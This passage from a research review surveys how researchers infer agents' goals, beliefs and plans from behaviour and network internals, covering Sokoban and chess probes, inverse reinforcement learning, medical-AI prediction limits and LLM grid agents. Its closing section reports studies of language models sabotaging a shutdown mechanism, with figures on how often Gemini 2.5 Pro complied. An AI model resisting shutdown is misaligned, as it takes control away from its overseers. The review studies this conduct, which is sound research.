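The agents were recurrent networks with 512 units. Besides learning to survive, most learned to predict their position relative to where they had started. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded the agents' paths, choices and activations. They divided the paths into phases, fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices of where to feed, and trained decoders to estimate past and future positions from the activations.

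The paths had a structure that the reward does not require. In a new arena, an agent made a series of loops out from the starting point and back, each covering new ground, as some insects do around their nests. Later it travelled more directly between feeding places it had already found. It preferred places it had visited recently and where it had seen more cows, met fewer predators and eaten less often.

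The agents' behaviour also changed in stages that the reward curves only partly showed. Early in training, agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 training iterations, they abruptly began to travel further, balance food against water and make more tools. In another comparison, agents that could see only what was in front of them ended up performing about as well as the others but searched differently, going further early on and covering some areas more densely.

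A decoder could use an agent's activations to predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this a strong indicator of planning. They argue that behaviour alone can hardly show whether an agent plans, because an agent walking towards food might have planned its route or might be deciding at every step.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. Decoding fell to chance in agents that had not learned to predict their position, so the useful information depended on an extra task the researchers had added. An agent's present position also helps to predict its future one, since an agent near the eastern edge, for instance, can't go much further east. A decoder could therefore beat the baseline, which used only the average distance travelled, even if the network contained no plan. The Sokoban researchers ruled out this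 explanation by changing the agent's plan and checking that it took the new route.

### What the game supplied

The Sokoban and chess results are among the strongest successes in working out an agent's policy from its internals. Researchers identified what an agent would do many moves ahead, traced how its weights produced the plan, and changed the plan and the behaviour together. The agent that took the longer route also shows that knowing the weights can correct a natural but wrong guess about what an agent prefers.

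The researchers depended on the game at every stage. They needed the rules to think of "the direction of the next push" as a concept. The probes' labels came from completed runs, so they reflect both the policy and the environment. If boxes sometimes slid on ice, the probes would predict their movements less accurately, even with the same network. Even the path channels were hard to read without the board, because their maps are up to two squares out of line with it. Taufeeque and colleagues found each offset by matching the channel to known objects and later moves. In chess, the puzzle collection supplied the correct line of play, and recognising a rook head requires knowing how a rook moves.

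The tests also relied on the rules of Sokoban, since an intervention counted as a success when the agent pushed a box along a longer route and still solved the level. The findings about the networks are no less sound for this, but they support fewer conclusions about an unfamiliar agent in an unfamiliar world. Sokoban is also deterministic and fully visible, so a good plan closely matches what happens. In a less predictable environment, an equally accurate reading of the plan would be less useful for predicting the result.

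### Could unsupervised methods do without the game?

With unsupervised methods, such as sparse autoencoders, researchers don't have to guess the concepts in advance. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a study of Leela's predecessor, points out that probes for a fixed list of concepts can miss everything outside the list and bias researchers towards what is on it. As an alternative, it tries matrix factorisation, which the CoinRun researchers had also used.

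Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They approximated both main parts of every layer with components that, like sparse autoencoders, produce sparse features and train without labels. Three chess players then rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. The two kinds of sparse feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, and ordinary neurons averaged 2.05.

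Lin and colleagues named each feature by looking at the squares where it was most active and proposing a meaning, then wrote a chess rule to check it. For a feature that detects the opponent's knights, the rule matched perfectly. For one labelled as a threat of checkmate by the opponent's queen, the rule held in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active in only 10% of the cases where the rule held. The label may be too broad, partly wrong, or both.

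They also examined a position where White can give checkmate in one move. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced this error to features that put too much weight on the defence of another pawn. Measuring how much each feature changes a move's probability requires only the network, but recognising that the network has missed a checkmate requires knowing the rules of chess.

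Other unsupervised work on game-playing agents also depends on understanding the environment. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) finds features without labels but needs an optimal rollout, a sequence of best moves, to find the ones related to planning. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies agents that sort shapes into buckets and evaluates its features against human-defined concepts such as the chosen shape and bucket.

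AI systems can now do some of the guessing and testing themselves. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of six language-model agents Sokoban and a trained DRC agent, and asked whether the DRC agent forms plans. They withheld Bush and colleagues' results and disabled web access. On average, the group recovered 8.33 of 11 findings, or 75.8%. It did best on the findings from probes and failed to discover that the DRC agent searches from both ends. The language models may have seen the original paper in training, but other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19%, so memory probably doesn't explain the whole result. The group chose its own concepts, but like Bush and colleagues, it had a working copy of the game for collecting labels and testing interventions.

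## How much do an agent's actions reveal about its goals and beliefs?

The Sokoban researchers could look inside the network they were studying. Someone who uses an AI system over the internet usually can't, and neither can a biologist studying a mouse's goals. They have to infer an agent's goals and beliefs from its actions. How much they can learn this way depends heavily on what they know about the environment and whether they can change it.

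### Many rewards fit one policy

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and known dynamics, and looks for a reward that would make the policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a condition that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. Let R list the reward for each state. Let P_π hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a the same probabilities if the agent always takes action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

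(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state, as in the earlier formula for V. The factor in front compares where the policy's action leads with where action a leads, so the condition holds when the agent could never gain by switching to a. An observer who doesn't know the dynamics can't write the condition, because P_π and P_a both contain them.

Usually many rewards would make the same policy optimal. In the corridor, the always-down agent earns 1 for leaving at the bottom. Suppose it also earns t for leaving at the top. From cell 1, going down is worth 0.81 and going up is worth t, so always going down is optimal as long as t is at most 0.81. An observer can't tell whether the agent dislikes the top, is indifferent to it, or likes it almost as much as the bottom. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because every policy is then equally good.

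Amin and Singh give a similar example in which an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip.

### What other environments add

An observer can separate these possibilities by changing the environment. In a corridor of n cells, the trip down from cell 1 is worth 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. An agent with t = 0.5 goes down if the corridor has seven cells, because the trip is worth 0.53, but goes up if it has eight, because the trip is worth only 0.48. An observer who sees this switch knows that t is between 0.48 and 0.53. Blocking the bottom exit would distinguish an agent that likes the top from one that avoids it.

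An agent's behaviour never reveals the units of its rewards. If runs never end, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational ambiguity and treat such rewards as the same. They call all other ambiguity about rewards experimental ambiguity, and prove that an experimenter who can choose any dynamics for the environment can remove it, unless the agent is indifferent to everything.

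Their method first pairs up the states. In each pair, the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state, and its choice shows which it prefers. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar knockout finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it is indifferent at α = 0.3, that state's reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The experimenter can search for the α that makes the agent indifferent in all these states at once, halving the range each time, so the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough.

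Real experimenters have less power than this. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add walls to a 10 × 10 maze, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of 100 random mazes, used alone, gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square. They prove that picking each new maze to rule out as many rewards as possible takes only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

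Fewer environments may be enough if the agent's choices are partly random, because the probabilities then show how much better one action is than another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) shows that, for agents that get a bonus for randomness, observing behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors in the same environment, can determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a matrix-rank test for whether a particular set of agents or environments is enough.

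All these results assume that the agent acts well in every environment the experimenter tries, but a trained network often doesn't. When the corridor's controls are reversed, the always-down network leaves at the top, and an observer who assumes it is optimal will conclude that it now prefers the top.

### Wrong assumptions about the agent

To infer a reward, an observer needs a model of how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies the three most common models. The first assumes the agent is optimal. The second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes it chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the expected return if the agent takes a in state s and then acts optimally. The larger β is, the more reliably the agent picks the best action. The third, maximal causal entropy, assumes the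 agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

Skalse and Abate ask when an observer with a wrong model of the agent will still infer a reward that has the same optimal policies as the real one. The optimality model tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model tolerates any agent that tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often. But if the inferred reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the Boltzmann and entropy models tolerate only a wrong estimate of how random the agent is.

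None of the three works if the observer is wrong about the dynamics or the discount factor. An agent trained in the reversed corridor chooses "up" everywhere and leaves at the bottom. An observer who knows this policy but thinks the controls are normal will infer that the agent wants the top. Now suppose the agent has t = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.6 per step. In cell 1 it goes up, because the trip down is worth only 0.36. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that t is at least 0.81.

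The 2022 proofs require exactly the same optimal policies, so they left open the possibility that small mistakes cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between the inferred and real rewards and concluded that very mild mistakes can cause very large errors. Observers can't easily avoid the problem by learning the behavioural model from the same data. The always-down agent could be competent and want the bottom, or it could want the top and always pick the worst action. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model does not settle such cases.

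Even an observer who makes no mistakes may infer a reward that fails to predict the agent under new dynamics. A reward with t = 0 fits the three-cell corridor perfectly, but it gives the wrong prediction in the eight-cell corridor if t is really 0.5.

### Two models of the same patients

Beliefs raise a similar problem. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and ask whether that is enough to predict its decisions after the environment changes. They represent the agent's beliefs as a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes, some of them hidden. Such a model also predicts what happens when an outside intervention sets a variable to a particular value. The agent chooses whatever its model predicts will work best. They call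 the agent grounded if its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer also sees those effects but can't see the agent's model.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which differ in ways nobody can observe, and their blood pressure is at level 0 or 1. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table lists the result of treatment 0 followed by the result of treatment 1, first in training and then according to two models the AI might have.

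| Patient type | Usual level | Results in training | Level fixed at 1, model A | Level fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails / works | fails / works | fails / works |
| 2 | 0 | fails / works | fails / fails | works / fails |
| 3 | 0 | works / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| 4 | 1 | works / works | works / works | works / works |
| 5 | 0 | fails / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
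| Success rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models reproduce the training results exactly, so an AI with either one would choose treatment 1 in training. Once patients take the second drug, an AI with model A still chooses treatment 1, but an AI with model B chooses treatment 0. More data from the training environment would not help the observer tell which model the AI has.

Bellot and colleagues calculate how much the possible models can differ. The preference gap is the success rate the AI expects from one treatment minus the rate it expects from the other. A grounded AI must correctly predict the results for patients of types 1 and 4, because they are already at level 1 and the second drug changes nothing for them. The other 60% of patients have never been at level 1, so the AI could believe anything about how they would respond there.

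The gap in favour of treatment 1 is lowest if the AI believes that, for those 60%, treatment 1 always fails and treatment 0 always works. It then expects success rates of 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0, so the gap is −0.4. This is model B. The gap in favour of treatment 0 is lowest if the AI believes the opposite about those 60%. Treatment 0 then works only for type 4, who are 20% of patients, and treatment 1 works for everyone, so the gap is −0.8. Model A comes close, with a gap of −0.6.

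If the first of these numbers were positive, the AI would prefer treatment 1 under every possible model, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. If the second were positive, the observer could rule out treatment 1. Both are negative, so the AI might choose either treatment. The training data narrow the range a little, because without them both bounds would be −1.

The theorem generalises this calculation. When the observer knows nothing more about the individual patient and the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, it reduces to

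lowest gap = (advantage observed at level 1) − (share of patients never observed at level 1).

The advantage is measured as a share of all patients. For treatment 1 it is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the lowest gap is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If 90% of patients were naturally at level 1 and treatment 1 had an advantage of 0.3 there, the lowest gap would be 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out a decision if, and only if, the lowest gap in favour of some alternative is positive. When no alternative has a positive lowest gap, they can always construct two models that fit the data but imply different best decisions, so no analysis of the same data can rule the decision out.

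Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment can be off by up to 0.1, the bounds fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. They also fall to −0.64 and −0.82 if the AI has learned, as in goal misgeneralisation, to pursue a substitute for success that is present in at least 90% of the cases where a treatment works. Data from several environments can tighten the bounds.

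The description of the change matters even more. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision, however much of it the observer has seen. Partial information helps. If both the AI and the observer know that 90% of the new patients will be at level 1, the lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least −0.55 instead of −1.

Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour at all. For example, an observer cannot tell from an AI's actions whether it thinks a patient would have done just as well had they belonged to another ethnic group, which is one definition of fairness. Bellot and colleagues prove that a belief in perfect fairness is compatible with any behaviour. Similarly, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) warns that a model of the environment recovered from a policy may make the policy look sensible and still have the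 wrong dynamics.

### Definitions of agency and intention that include the environment

Because an agent's behaviour in one environment can fit many different goals and beliefs, some researchers define goals and intentions by how the agent would behave in several. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice got worse and the mouse slipped 75% of the time, going left would be better. A mouse that had time to learn this would start going left, which shows that it chooses a direction because of where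 it expects to end up. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe got wider.

The same kind of test shows whether an agent values something as an end or only as a means. If the experimenters make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of its position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. It therefore cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

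By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning and conclude that the training process is an agent, but the trained policy, with its weights frozen, generally isn't. The always-down network, for instance, doesn't adapt when the controls are reversed, but its training would have.

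This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find an agent's goal in its weights, because a frozen network often has no goal in this sense apart from the process that trained it. A network with memory could be an exception if it detected that the controls were reversed and adjusted its actions to compensate. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to specify the altered environment and work out how the network responds to it.

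Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a measure of intention for investigating accidents. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Let P be the probability of a collision under the car's policy from a given state, and let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve from there. The intention-quotient is

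ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

The quotient is 1 if the car drives as though it were trying to hit the pedestrian and 0 if it does everything possible to avoid a collision. The denominator, which they call the scope of agency, is the difference that the car's choices could make. If the scope is small, even a high quotient is weak evidence. P_max and P_min depend only on the environment and on which policies count as reasonable, not on the car's network.

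In their simulated case, the road is slippery and a parked truck hides the pedestrian. Averaged over the run, the quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, below their threshold of 0.5. They therefore varied how slippery the road was and where, how cautiously the pedestrian behaved, and whether the truck was there. Over 21 scenarios, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, which by their thresholds is evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. Another driving policy had a quotient of only 0.14 over 26 scenarios. For a third, the quotient was still near 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and the result was inconclusive.

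The method needs a correct model of the environment. An investigator who thinks the brakes worked better than they did could mistake an unavoidable collision for an intentional one. The method also doesn't account for what the car believed. A car whose cameras never detect pedestrians might drive much like one aiming for them, and get a similar score. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge this gap and claim only that their method provides incomplete evidence of intention.

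### Would examining the network settle it?

Researchers might be able to remove these ambiguities by looking inside the agent. Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty about the medical AI to observers not knowing its internal mechanisms. If researchers found that the network predicts that treatment 1 will fail and treatment 0 will work for patients of types 2, 3 and 5 at level 1, they would know that it has model B. They could then predict that it will choose treatment 0 once it learns about the second drug, which they could not have predicted from its behaviour in training. Taufeeque and colleagues used their Sokoban agent's weights in this way to correct a wrong guess about its preference for short routes.

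However, the network may not contain an answer about its goals or beliefs. Bellot and colleagues use a causal model to describe the AI's decisions mathematically, but they don't claim that the network contains one. A network that has only learned to give treatment 1 may contain no prediction about type 3 patients at level 1, and the weights of the always-down network may contain no information about the top exit's value. A network can also contain more than one answer. The CoinRun network, for example, used different substitutes for the coin to choose actions and to estimate value.

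Researchers would also need to know how the change will appear in the network's inputs. Suppose the medical AI's inputs include blood pressure but not the patient's other drugs. The network then receives the same input for someone on the second drug as for someone who is naturally at level 1. In training, treatment 1 worked for all patients at level 1 and treatment 0 for only half of them, so a well-trained network would probably give treatment 1. If the patient's file mentions the second drug, the same network might give treatment 0. Researchers can run the network on both inputs, but they need a description of the hospital to know which one it will receive.

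Researchers could predict the AI's choice perfectly and still not know what will happen to the patients. Suppose they establish that the AI has model B, knows about the second drug and will give treatment 0, expecting it to work for 80% of patients. It will if model B is true of the real patients, but if model A is true of them, treatment 0 will work for only 20%, and treatment 1 would have worked for 80%. Both models fit everything that happened in training, so if the weights reflect only that training, researchers can't tell from them which model is right. To find out, someone has to study how patients on the second drug respond.

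## When an agent errs, did it misread its environment or choose badly?

A medical AI with the wrong model of its patients would make choices that are bad for them but sensible given that model. Another agent may model its environment accurately and still choose the wrong action. The two faults can look the same to an outside observer.

Suppose the corridor's reward is in cell 2, so the correct move from cell 3 is "up", but the agent goes down and leaves. Its network may have represented its position as cell 1, where "down" would have been correct, in which case the agent had a false belief. Or the network may have represented its position correctly and produced "down" anyway, which is a bad choice. A better sensor might correct the false belief but wouldn't prevent the bad choice. Bellot and colleagues' theorem limits what behaviour alone can reveal about an agent's beliefs, so other researchers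 have tried to read the beliefs from the network and check whether the action makes sense given them.

### Judging moves on the agent's own map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigated grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. At each step the model received a text drawing of the grid, reasoned briefly and named a direction. Because the drawing showed the whole grid, any false belief had to come from how the model processed the text. The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest.

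To decode the model's map, the researchers recorded activations from a middle layer at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to take these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predict whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. They built the map by repeating this for every square. A linear probe labelled only 39.1% of squares correctly, but a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units reached about 70%. The network's maps often show the goal on several neighbouring squares and miss many walls. Still, its best single guess for the agent's or the goal's position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

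Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on both the real grid and the decoded map. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a move would be right almost half the time even on a map with the goal in a random place. The share was well above that, at 88.4%, on grids with few walls, but the agent made few mistakes there. In mazes, where it made the most mistakes, the share was only 37.4%.

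The agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map. On average, 86.9% were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the map. On 15 × 15 grids, about 13% of all moves were optimal only on the decoded map, and about the same share only on the real grid. If the agent had been acting on the decoded map, far more moves should have been optimal only on the map. Arghal and colleagues reply that a single best guess discards the model's uncertainty about positions. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but extra candidates make almost any move easier to justify.

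Nobody has shown that the model uses the map the probe decoded, and activation patching did little to settle the question. On 7 × 7 grids, the researchers moved the agent or the goal so that the best move changed, then copied activations from one version into the other. Copying a single layer's activations never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probe had decoded the map. Copying every layer at once did change the move, but that is nearly the same as running the model on the other grid.

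Some of the agent's mistakes had little to do with its map. Arghal and colleagues put a key into a grid that had no door to unlock. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. An imprecise map would not explain why the agent favoured one particular object. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

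### Right values, wrong moves

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a very different pattern in the same model and in two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their grid was only 5 × 5 squares. The agent could see just the four squares next to it, but every prompt listed all the squares it had seen so far. The smaller Qwen model still reached the goal on only 12.6% of maps, and in 81.2% of its runs it looped between the same two actions. Misreading the map doesn't seem to be the main cause, because a linear probe reproduced everything the agent had been told about the map, without error, in 72% to 80% of states.

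Luo and colleagues therefore asked whether the network also represents how good each action is. To train a probe for this, they needed the correct values. In the grid they knew the dynamics, so they could calculate them:

V(s, a) = −d(sₐ, g),

where sₐ is the square that action a leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest route between them on the map known so far. Unseen squares count as open, so the agent gets no blame for heading towards a wall it could not have known about.

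No such formula exists for WebShop, the simulated online shop. The researchers instead took pages where the agent might plausibly click on at least two products, tried each click, and let the agent continue from each one 40 times. They used the average final reward, between 0 and 1, as the click's value. The "right" click is therefore the one after which this agent does best, and a more skilful shopper might prefer another. The standard error of each average can be as high as 0.5/√40, or about 0.08, so some labels are probably wrong where the clicks have similar values.

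The researchers then compared the probe's favourite action with the agent's actual choice in the same states:

| Environment | Model | Only the probe right | Only the agent right | Both right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen 7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 39.6% | 0.3% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 62.2% | 0.2% |
| Grid | Qwen 32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 64.0% | 1.6% |
| WebShop | Qwen 7B | 43.9% | 8.3% | 40.4% | 7.4% |
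| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| WebShop | Qwen 32B | 39.8% | 9.5% | 40.4% | 10.3% |

In the grid, a probe on the smaller Qwen model's activations found the best move in about 98% of states, while the model chose it in about 41%. By this measure, nearly all the grid mistakes were bad choices.

Luo and colleagues also tried to make the agents use these values. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had little effect. The best direction for reading values from activations may not be one along which the activations naturally vary. So the researchers fitted a map from values to activations, Δh ≈ BΔv, where Δv is a difference in action values and Δh is the corresponding difference in activations. In the grid, they measured these differences between two copies of a prompt, one with a given square marked as blocked and the other with it marked as free. Edits based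 on B shifted the agents' preferences more consistently, mostly in later layers, and random edits of the same size did not reproduce the pattern.

Finally, they used the probe to pick an action at each step and B to push the agent towards it. On 100 test maps, the smaller Qwen model's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, GPT-OSS-20B's from 58% to 64%, and the larger Qwen model's from 59% to 68%. The larger Qwen model's average reward in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452. These gains show that the edits can improve behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the agent already had the information to choose better, because the promoted actions came from a probe trained on the correct values. In the grid, the program also replaced any move into a known obstacle with the valid move the probe ranked highest, which may account for part of the improvement.

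The two studies reach different conclusions about GPT-OSS-20B, but they could both be right. One gave the model a drawing of up to 225 squares, and the other gave it a list of what it knew about 25 squares. A model may well misread a large maze but read a small one correctly and still choose badly in it. If so, we can't say whether the model misreads its environment or chooses badly without specifying the environment and how the prompt describes it.

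### Could the probe be doing the agent's work?

Both studies depend on probes, which researchers train on correct answers. A probe might therefore learn to compute the answer itself from other information in the activations. The prompt contains the grid, so a powerful enough probe could solve the maze even if the activations held only a copy of the prompt. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that the agent had worked out the route.

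Luo and colleagues have a fairly good defence for the grid. Their probe is linear, so it can only add up activations with fixed weights. No such sum over "blocked" and "free" labels gives the length of a shortest route in general, because the effect of one obstacle depends on where the others are. The network must therefore have done at least part of the route calculation. In states where the agent had to take a detour, the probe also beat a simple rule that ranks moves by distance to the goal and ignores obstacles. In the shop, the rival rule ranked products by how closely their wording matched the instruction. That rule was already a strong guide, so the shop results are weaker evidence of what the network had worked out.

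Arghal and colleagues' map probe is nonlinear, so it is more open to the objection that the probe works out the map itself instead of reading it from the agent's activations. They guarded against this better in a separate experiment, where they trained probes to predict the agent's next ten moves. Each probe had to output all ten at once, so it couldn't build later moves on earlier ones. They also compared probes with one, two and four layers, reasoning that if the probe were doing the navigation, the largest should do best. The two-layer probe did best overall, though the four-layer probe may have done worse only because 3,000 training runs were too few for it. The two-layer probe predicted the next move 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before and 25% by chance. But it got the first five moves all correct at most 7.3% of the time.

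Comparing a probe with a model's own answers can also be unfair when only the probe has been trained on the task. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave language models transcripts of failed agent runs and asked which step had caused the failure. On the shorter transcripts, Qwen2.5-7B named the right step at most 14.3% of the time, while a probe on its activations found it 47.6% of the time. They conclude that the model represents the answer internally but doesn't output it. However, the probe, unlike the model, was trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark, so it may have learned only where in a transcript mistakes tend to occur.

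Zheng and colleagues have better evidence from an intervention. They found attention heads that focus on the failing step and used them to steer the heads that write the answer, which raised the model's own score to 30.2%. They needed labelled examples to find the first group of heads, but not to run the edited model. Such an intervention is more convincing than any probe score because it tests whether the information can reach the output. By that standard, there is a reasonable case that the agent in Luo and colleagues' grid knew its environment but chose badly, while the case that agents in Arghal and colleagues' grids acted on a false map is still weak.

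### Buttons that do not exist

Live websites are harder to study than grids. The probe predicted when Aghzal and colleagues' web agent would invent a page element, but it doesn't show why. The network may have represented the page as having a search box, or represented the page correctly and searched by default. When the researchers translated the later layers' activations into words, "Search", "Find" and "Explore" dominated in the failed cases. This suggests that the model never adapted a generic plan to the page, which is compatible with both explanations.

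The interventions don't settle the question either. The steering that fixed 85% of the invented actions used a probe direction from the point where the model starts to name the page element. A direction from earlier, at the end of the prompt, fixed at most 41.5% and broke 10.8% of the valid actions. With the reformatted action list, the later direction fixed only 58.1%.

Aghzal and colleagues' best component edit fixed only 8.9% of the invented actions. It tripled the output of every attention head in one layer and halved the output of three feed-forward layers, the other main part of the network. When they amplified a single feed-forward layer tenfold, the model sometimes wrote gibberish instead of the plausible names it normally invents, so this edit caused a different failure from the one they wanted to explain.

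Researchers would normally look for the cause with a matched pair, two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs. In a grid, they can create one by moving the goal. On live websites, a valid action and an invented one usually come from different tasks, pages and histories, so swapping activations between them would mix the effects of all these differences.

Aghzal and colleagues tried to create pairs by taking the agent's chosen valid action off the list and running the model again. Only 38% of these changes led to an invented action, so most of the pairs lacked the contrast they needed. The two runs also diverged at the very next step, where they selected the same page element only 28.1% of the time and the pages they had reached shared only about half their words. From then on, any difference in activations could come from the new page instead of the original change.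 A researcher can put both agents back on the same square of a grid and continue, but can rarely do the equivalent on a live website.

Even on a single page, the relevant part of the input varied. Adding noise to the list of actions changed the agent's decision when the chosen element appeared nowhere else in the input. In about half of the valid steps, though, the agent had used the same element before and could copy the name from its own history.

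### Which part of the history led to the action?

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, developed a method for tracing an action back to what the agent has read and written. They divide the history into pieces C₁, C₂ and so on, such as the user's request, a retrieved memory or a tool's output. They then show the model one more piece at a time and measure how likely it finds the action a that it eventually took. The gain from piece i is

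gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁).

If a memory raises the action's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, for example, its gain is log 6, or about 1.8.

Within the most influential pieces, they score each sentence s by adding two quantities. One is how much the action's log probability falls when they delete the sentence. The other is the log probability given the sentence alone, minus the log probability given the whole history up to that point. The whole-history terms cancel, which leaves

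score(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | everything except s).

A sentence scores highly if the action is more likely given that sentence alone than given everything else.

In one example, a customer asks for an update on a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund. The method traces this to a stored memory that refunds had earned high ratings. In another, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The sentence that most influenced the recommendation is the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. Neither agent seems to have misread the request. These look like bad choices, because both agents gave too much weight to an earlier success. By contrast, a delivery agent follows its instructions when it moves a parcel from the front door to the garage because its memory recorded heavy rain and a high risk.

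Qian and colleagues asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have caused each action. In 94% of cases, the method's top sentence was one that all five had marked. But this covers only eight runs, which the researchers constructed themselves, and people's judgements of what should have influenced an agent may differ from what did. The method also has trouble with repetition, because if the same fact appears twice, the earlier mention receives most of the gain, and deleting either one may change very little. This would make it hard to analyse the web agent that could copy an element's name from its history.

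The attribution also goes back only as far as the text. It would be the same if the report of heavy rain were false, so someone has to check the weather to find out whether the delivery agent was acting on a false belief.

### Testing a motive by editing the setting

Researchers can sometimes learn why an agent misbehaves by changing its situation, without examining its activations. Palisade Research reported that some language models sabotage a shutdown mechanism, which might suggest a drive for self-preservation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and their team tested a more ordinary explanation, that the models did not know which of two conflicting instructions to follow.

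In their version of the experiment, the agent runs a command to get each maths problem and has to submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem comes a warning that the next request will shut the machine down. An agent that obeys and asks for the next problem can't finish its task. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions:

| What the agent is told | Requested the next problem at once |
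|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
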